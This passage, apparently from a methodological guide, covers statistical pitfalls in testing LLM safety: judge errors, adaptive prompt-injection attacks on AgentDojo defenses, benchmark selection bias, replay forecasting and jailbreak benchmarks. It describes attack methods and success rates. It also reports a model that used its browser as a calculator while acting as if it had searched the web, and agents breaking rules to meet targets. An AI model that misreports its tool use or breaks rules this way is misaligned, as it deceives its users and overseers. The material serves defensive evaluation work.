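Errors by the judge matter more when testers keep only the best attempt. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent. Over 392 harmless responses to one request, it has a 98% chance of making at least one error, so a safe model would appear to fail on nearly every request. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

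Even with one try per goal, a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If a is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

(true positive rate × a) + (false positive rate × (1 − a))

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more real successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

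Averaging over attack methods has the opposite effect from keeping the best attempt, and can understate how often an attacker would succeed by trying them all. He et al. tested their own defense, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's task. Across six adaptive attacks, the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases, as the figures suggest, these are 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs. An attacker who tried all six methods could therefore have succeeded in up to 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%) on one model and 9 (22.5%) on the other. The true figures are lower if several methods succeeded in the same cases.

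The success rate of attacks on PIGuard rose from 0% in the static test to 28% when the attacker adapted, so the static test greatly overstated the filter's protection. PIGuard still cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by almost half, from 52.4% when the agent had no defense to 28%.

### When the search fails

Failure to find a working attack may reflect a poor search rather than a strong defense. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to behave the same way whether or not the text they read contained an injection. On one model, this lowered the success rate of static attacks in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. The paper then tested PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from a reward given whenever an attack works. For most combinations of model and defense, PISmith never received a reward, so it could not learn which attempts were better.

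Dhouib and colleagues left the results out of their comparison and limited their claims to static attacks, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They were right to do so, because an attacker that can't get started gives almost no information about a defense, and a few partial successes might have been enough for it to start learning.

Some of AutoDojo's results show more directly that an adaptive score can be too low. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, the static attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and the adaptive attack only 34.7%. Ma and colleagues had given AutoDojo some existing attacks as starting points, including the static one, but required it to return something new so they could measure what the new injections added. The new injections were subtler than the originals, which made them less effective against an agent that would have obeyed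 a blunt command.

A real attacker has no such rule and could reuse the old injection whenever it worked better, so the success rate available to that attacker is at least the higher of the two figures. The same applies to ROPE, a defense that tracks where sensitive values come from. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE scores 4.4% against adaptive attacks and 6.4% against static ones. The lower adaptive score does not mean that an adaptive attacker is less dangerous.

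Another experiment confirms that AutoDojo's search doesn't find the best possible attack. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model tailored its injections so heavily to getting past the filter that they no longer worked on the agent. An ideal attacker could never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The published rates are therefore best read as lower limits on what a skilled attacker could do under the same conditions.

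### What a clean result can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean sheet, a benchmark result with no failures, should change a person's beliefs. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is risky rather than acceptable, given a fixed testing budget. Evidence of risk and evidence of safety have separate ceilings, and a clean sheet is the strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can provide.

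Suppose a risky system gives a harmful response to a share p₁ of prompts and an acceptable system to a smaller share p₀. If the n prompts are independent, a clean sheet multiplies the odds that the system is risky by

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

The likelihood ratio for a test result with no failures is the chance of that result from a risky system divided by the chance of it from an acceptable system. If the two chances are nearly equal, the result provides almost no evidence about which kind of system produced it.

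The table shows the results of Kaur's formula for a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The calculation assumes that the acceptable system fails half as often as the risky one, and that the two are equally likely before the test.

| Harm rates (risky, acceptable) | Chance of a clean sheet if risky | Chance of a clean sheet if acceptable | Probability of being risky after a clean sheet | Probability of being risky after one failure |
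|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01%, 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 49% | 66% |

For the common harm in the first row, a risky system would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, so seeing no failures lowers the probability that the system is risky from 50% to 7%. Even one failure is reassuring, because a risky system should produce far more. For the rare harm in the last row, both systems would almost always have no failures, so seeing none barely changes the probability.

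Larger benchmarks help, but the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Kaur calculates that reducing the odds of risk tenfold requires 458 prompts without a failure if the risky rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%. At 0.001%, it would require about 460,000. This would exceed the 100,000 independent trials that Kaur gives as an example of a practical limit.

A test that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on the harm rate. With no failures in 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That may be low enough for a minor harm. For a catastrophic harm, a developer who reported only that the test found nothing would be leaving out the most important part of the result, which is the upper limit.

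These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the population of interest. Near-duplicate prompts, like those in AdvBench, provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts. Selection bias is a more serious problem. As Kaur points out, a test with no harmful responses puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test.

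The same reasoning applies to adversarial testing if we treat a whole campaign as a single trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the responses to earlier ones, hasn't run 100 independent tests. This greatly weakens the result for Deep and colleagues' output filter. Zero leaks in 15,000 independent trials would put the 95% upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%, but zero leaks in six independent campaigns would be consistent with a campaign succeeding up to 39% of the time, even by the study's narrow definition of a leak.

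One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts if it separates risky systems from acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of attackers who would succeed against 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the odds that the system is risky fall by a factor of nine. To get the same evidence about a harm with a risky rate of 0.1%, a developer would need to run about 4,400 prompts without seeing that harm.

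If the attackers would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, their failure lowers the odds that the system is unacceptable only by a factor of 1.5, and their success would raise those odds by only 6%. An attacker who can break almost any system is good at exposing false claims of invulnerability but poor at identifying which of two systems is safer.

To judge a failed attack campaign, we need to know how often the same attackers succeed against systems with a known weakness and how often they succeed against acceptable ones. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build models they could use to measure the first rate, but almost none publish it.

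## How can the bias be detected and reduced?

Developers can reduce selection bias when they write test items, when they split the items into development and test sets, and when they combine the results. Each method below corrects a different part of the bias.

### Freezing the component and using outside authors

The most direct method is to have different people build the component and its test. The developers first freeze the component by recording its exact version and making no further changes. People who haven't read its rules or prompts then write the test items. The developers run the test and report the score before they repair anything. They then move the missed items into the regression set, which they use to check that repairs still work, and stop counting those items towards the miss rate.

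Freezing a system's rules before writing the test items is not enough if the team that built the system also writes the items. The *AgentTrust* team wrote its 630 items after freezing the rules, yet the rule layer did about as well on them as on the items that had guided its development.

Outside authors can introduce the opposite bias, as Young may have done by favouring attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Benchmark builders can reduce this by asking outside authors for ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, and by having someone else label the cases.

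Developers can also let others check that a freeze happened. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a test of a system that checks factual claims. Its developers fixed the system's version and used version control, which records each change to a file, to save their plan for when to stop the test. The test program would not start unless the plan was on record and unchanged. During the run, the developers looked only at the overall score and each dataset's score, and they did not read results for individual claims until the final score was fixed. They changed the test program twice during the run and recorded both changes.

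These precautions stop developers from tuning a system halfway through a test or ending the test when the score looks good, but they can't show that the items were a fair choice.

A frozen component can still behave differently if something it depends on changes. Some guardrails are probes that read the main model's internal activations, so an update to the main model changes their input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes running a frozen probe on the same harmless items before and after the update, then dividing the second false alarm rate by the first. The probe counts as damaged if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, a probe that flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless requests before the update and 25 afterwards would have a ratio of 2.5. A low ratio may look like an improvement, but the probe may be giving everything lower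 scores and missing more attacks, so testers should also rerun the dangerous items.

The main drawback of this method is that each new estimate needs new items. If the true miss rate is around 10%, a team needs about 140 new dangerous items to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A team that releases a new version every month may be able to do this only for major versions.

### Holding out whole categories

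Developers need to test a component on examples they didn't use to train or tune it. They often set aside a random part of their collection for this, but a random split puts similar threats in both the tuning and test sets. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests avoided this by holding out whole datasets, and developers can also hold out whole categories of threat. For the office assistant, they could keep every example of payment fraud away from the people who tune the LLM judge, then test the judge on payment fraud.

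In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much the type of split matters for safety routers. A router reads each request and sends it to the model it predicts will respond most safely. The main experiment used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The ranges in the table cover groups of 2 to 44 models.

| Measurement | Random split | Whole categories held out |
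|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting which responses will be harmful | 0.856 | 0.651 |
| Router's harm rate, compared with the best single model | 1.5 to 3.6 points lower | 3.6 to 8.2 points higher |
| Extra harm from having to choose the single model in advance | 0.3 to 3.0 points | 4.5 to 11.3 points |

The best single model in the second row is the one that did best on the test requests, and no developer could know beforehand which model that would be. The third row gives the difference in harm between that model and the one that did best on the training requests.

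A developer who used a random split would conclude that the router is safer than even a perfectly chosen single model, but on new categories the router does worse than that model. The paper's main point is that much of this reversal comes from comparing the router with a perfectly chosen model, which is unrealistic. Compared with the model that looked best in training, the router still did slightly better on new categories, by 0.7 to 3.1 points on average. Almost all of that gain came from sending every request to one good model rather than choosing a model for each request.

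The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on what developers want to claim. If future requests will come from the same categories as past ones, a random split gives a fair estimate, because the router can legitimately use what it has learned about those categories. To support a claim about unfamiliar threats, the test set must contain categories that were left out of training. Developers who can't tell which situation they will face should report results from both splits.

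The size of the difference also varies a lot. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven safety datasets, using pairs of models, and the difference passed the statistical test they had set in advance on only three. In three of the other four, some models had produced no harmful responses at all, which left little room for a difference. In the main experiment, removing copyright requests reduced the difference between the two splits from 4.1 points to 1.1 for pairs of models. The study covers routers rather than filters, so we can't use it to determine how far a filter's score would fall.

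If developers test a component by holding out one of seven categories at a time, they get only seven chances to see how it handles an unfamiliar category, however many requests each contains. Holding out a category also leaves less variety for tuning. The released component will usually have been tuned on all seven, so it may do somewhat better than the versions they tested.

### Auditing what a benchmark leaves out

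Developers can't hold out a type of threat for testing if nobody has collected examples of it. The easiest way to deal with gaps is to list the known ones, but Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for unknown gaps by experiment. Their method, SafeAudit, turns a benchmark's lessons into rules, gives the rules to an agent, and counts how often the agent still behaves unsafely in new situations. It has four steps:

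1. An LLM reads each benchmark case and writes a rule that would prevent the failure, in the form of something the agent must or must not do.
2. A program picks a small set of rules that together prevent the benchmark's failures, and a person removes duplicates.
3. An LLM lists sequences of tool calls that a user might plausibly set off and works out how each could go wrong. It then turns 25 such patterns into 20 test cases each.
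4. The testers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and drop each new case once the agent handles it safely.

The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 new cases that are still unsafe after the last rule. In one of these cases, the agent had to use a payment link from the email that contained an invoice. It replied to the right email but took the link from a forwarded message in a different thread.

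Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in four environments each, such as email or travel, with three older models as the agent. They report that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. The share missed averaged about 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, but individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78%. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, every result was below 20%. In 31 of 36 comparisons, SafeAudit found more of the missed unsafe cases than either of two simpler ways of generating tests.

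The uncovered rate depends on the agent and the judge as well as the benchmark. With rules from the same email benchmark, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5, probably because a stronger model can apply a rule to situations the rule doesn't mention. In most environments, an LLM that compared the remaining cases with the original benchmark judged more than half of them to be new patterns. The others resembled cases the benchmark already had, so the agent may have failed to follow an existing rule. A second judge lowered GPT-4o-mini's uncovered rate for email to 45.8% but raised its rate for banking from 37.8% to 43.6%.

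An audit like this can also miss gaps, because the LLM that writes the cases overlooks some dangers too. As the number of cases grew, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. That could mean the LLM had stopped producing new kinds of cases, even if more dangers remained. The cases also involve well-meaning or careless users rather than attackers.

For these reasons, the remaining unsafe cases are more useful to a developer than the rate. If the office assistant's benchmark covers deleting files but the audit finds the agent overwriting them, the developers know to add items on overwriting.

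### Replaying real conversations

An audit can find kinds of danger missing from a benchmark, but developers need data from real use to measure how common those dangers are. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes the replay method behind forecasts like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An LLM then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI applies the same checks to real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

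OpenAI samples these conversations at random rather than for their difficulty, so the forecasts avoid the bias of its difficult test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on the difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

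The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

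For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that replay did about as well overall as simply assuming that each behaviour would be as common as with the previous model, which takes much less work. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11. Developers can't know in advance which behaviours will change, so this advantage may still justify the extra work.

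Replay has several blind spots:

- Some users are missing. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. An office assistant's users would mostly fall outside it.
- Rare harms may not appear. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.
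- Attackers can't adapt. The sample includes people who attacked the old model, but their messages stay the same. Someone who would have found a new weakness in the new model isn't represented.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. A new version of the office assistant shouldn't send real emails during a test. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using another LLM to simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. It then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, the code and examples of past tool results, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

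Outside testers can use public conversations, but the results are less accurate. Estimates from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time.

Testing an input filter this way is simpler, because the developers can run logged requests through it, but dangerous requests are hard to find. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten dangerous ones. The sample is large enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but ten dangerous requests are too few to estimate the miss rate. Checking only the requests that the filter blocked would reveal no misses. The developers could instead sample suspicious requests more heavily, including some that the filter let through, and then weight each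 request by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### Testing the same requests with and without an attack

Ordinary traffic contains few attacks, and a set of attacks can't show how a system handles plain requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of request in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. They call the rise in unsafe responses the resilience gap. The underlying requests and the judge stay the same, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

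| Hazard | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 points |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 points |
| All 11 hazards | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 points |

Under attack, violent crime is about as risky as the other hazards, but judging by plain requests alone, it would look like the hazard the models handle best by far. Only three of the 192 responses to plain requests about violent crime were unsafe (1.6%). A benchmark made only of attacks would hide that the models almost always refuse these requests.

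The pairing doesn't remove selection bias from either column. To choose the requests, the researchers ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They then ranked these by how many models had answered safely, kept the top 75 for each hazard, and had two people choose 24. A request that all 12 models refused could not enter the benchmark, so 11.1% isn't an estimate of how often models fail on harmful requests in general. The rate under attack depends on the mix of techniques. Role-play and similar templates succeeded 35.7% of the time and several other types less than 15%, so a benchmark with more role-play would have reported a larger gap.

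Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of the responses. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

The judge is a more serious problem. On a set of responses with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.7% under attack. Its error rates must therefore have been different in the benchmark, so nobody can use the published rates to correct the scores.

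Maple and colleagues also disclose that one of the eight models they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate one of the 11 attacks. They had meant to exclude any model that helped to create the attacks, but discovered the overlap only after the test. They calculated that if the model's unsafe rate under attack is R, removing that attack could lower it by at most (1 − R)/10. For a rate of 30%, that would be 7 percentage points. They plan to check for such overlaps before testing next time, which would take almost no effort.

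### When benchmarks disagree

A developer who uses several benchmarks may find that they rank the same systems differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the unsafe rates for three of the models.

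| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok looks like the least safe of the 12 models on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four benchmarks using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was 0.10, which is no more agreement than chance would produce.

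The benchmarks' results can disagree without the benchmarks being wrong, because they test different risks. A model can refuse harmful tasks and still obey instructions planted in a web page. InjecAgent also had almost no effect on the calculation, because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on it.

The 100% scores on AgentDojo are harder to accept. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack on AgentDojo tasks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Opus. Li and colleagues argue that the scores reflect real vulnerability because the rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if a scoring error had counted resisted attacks as successes. Correcting such an error would also turn the study's strongest disagreement, between AgentDojo and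 ODCV-Bench, into agreement. Nothing in the paper establishes that this happened, but someone should check individual transcripts before relying on the result.

Whatever the explanation, averaging the four scores would be a mistake. GPT-5.4 would average 32% and Grok 46%, but neither number measures any risk a user faces. It is better to report each kind of risk separately and to investigate when two tests of the same risk give conflicting results.

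### A combined test of the office assistant

Combining results makes sense within one target population if the weights come from that population. Suppose the office assistant's developers want to know its miss rate for the dangerous inputs it receives in ordinary use. They collect 500 such inputs from incident reports and a random sample of logs, sort them into four kinds and estimate how common each kind is. Outside authors then write 200 new items of each kind, modelled on the real cases, and the developers test a frozen version of the complete assistant on them.

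| Kind of danger | Estimated share | Items | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | 50% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Files sent to the wrong person | 35% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Instructions planted in documents | 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Fraudulent payment requests | 5% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The assistant missed 114 of the 800 items, or 14%. But the benchmark contains far more payment fraud than real use does. Weighting each category's miss rate by its estimated share of real use gives 1% + 3.5% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 7.5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points.

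Using equal numbers of items for each kind reduces precision only slightly. The best possible division of the 800 items would lower the margin of error only to 1.6 points, and would leave fewer than 80 items for payment fraud, where the assistant does worst.

The margin of error doesn't include uncertainty about the shares. If planted instructions became three times as common and destructive commands fell to 30%, the miss rate would rise to 10.1% with no change to the assistant. The developers can recalculate the miss rate whenever they have new logs, without running the test again. Incident reports contain only the dangers that somebody noticed, so the developers also need the random sample of logs.

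Some dangers may not fit any of the four kinds. Suppose 10 of the 500 inputs (2%) don't. The developers have no items like these, so the miss rate for them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall miss rate is then between 7.4% and 9.4%, before allowing for sampling error. If 20% of the inputs didn't fit, the range would be 6% to 26%, and writing items for those inputs would be more useful than adding items to the four kinds.

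The developers also hire three outside attackers for two weeks and give them five goals, such as sending a client file to an outside address. The attackers may use any input, and they reach two of the goals. The developers should report this result separately, with the budget and the attackers' level of access, and leave it out of the 7.5% figure, which covers only ordinary use.

### What a report should disclose

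Readers can judge selection bias only if they know how testers chose the items. Of the 45 benchmarks and related works that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 leave out even basic details such as the number of tasks or tools. Testers can explain their choices without publishing the items. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they describe in detail how they chose the requests.

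A report on a component's benchmark score should state:

- who wrote and labelled the items, and whether they had seen the component's rules, prompts or earlier results
- when the developers froze the component, and whether the score comes from before or after any repairs
- why the testers kept or dropped items, and how many they dropped at each step
- the target population, the source of any weights, and the known dangers that the test leaves out
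- the counting rule, including the number of tries, how "review" verdicts count, and the judge's error rates
- the exact versions of the component, the main model, the judge and the item set
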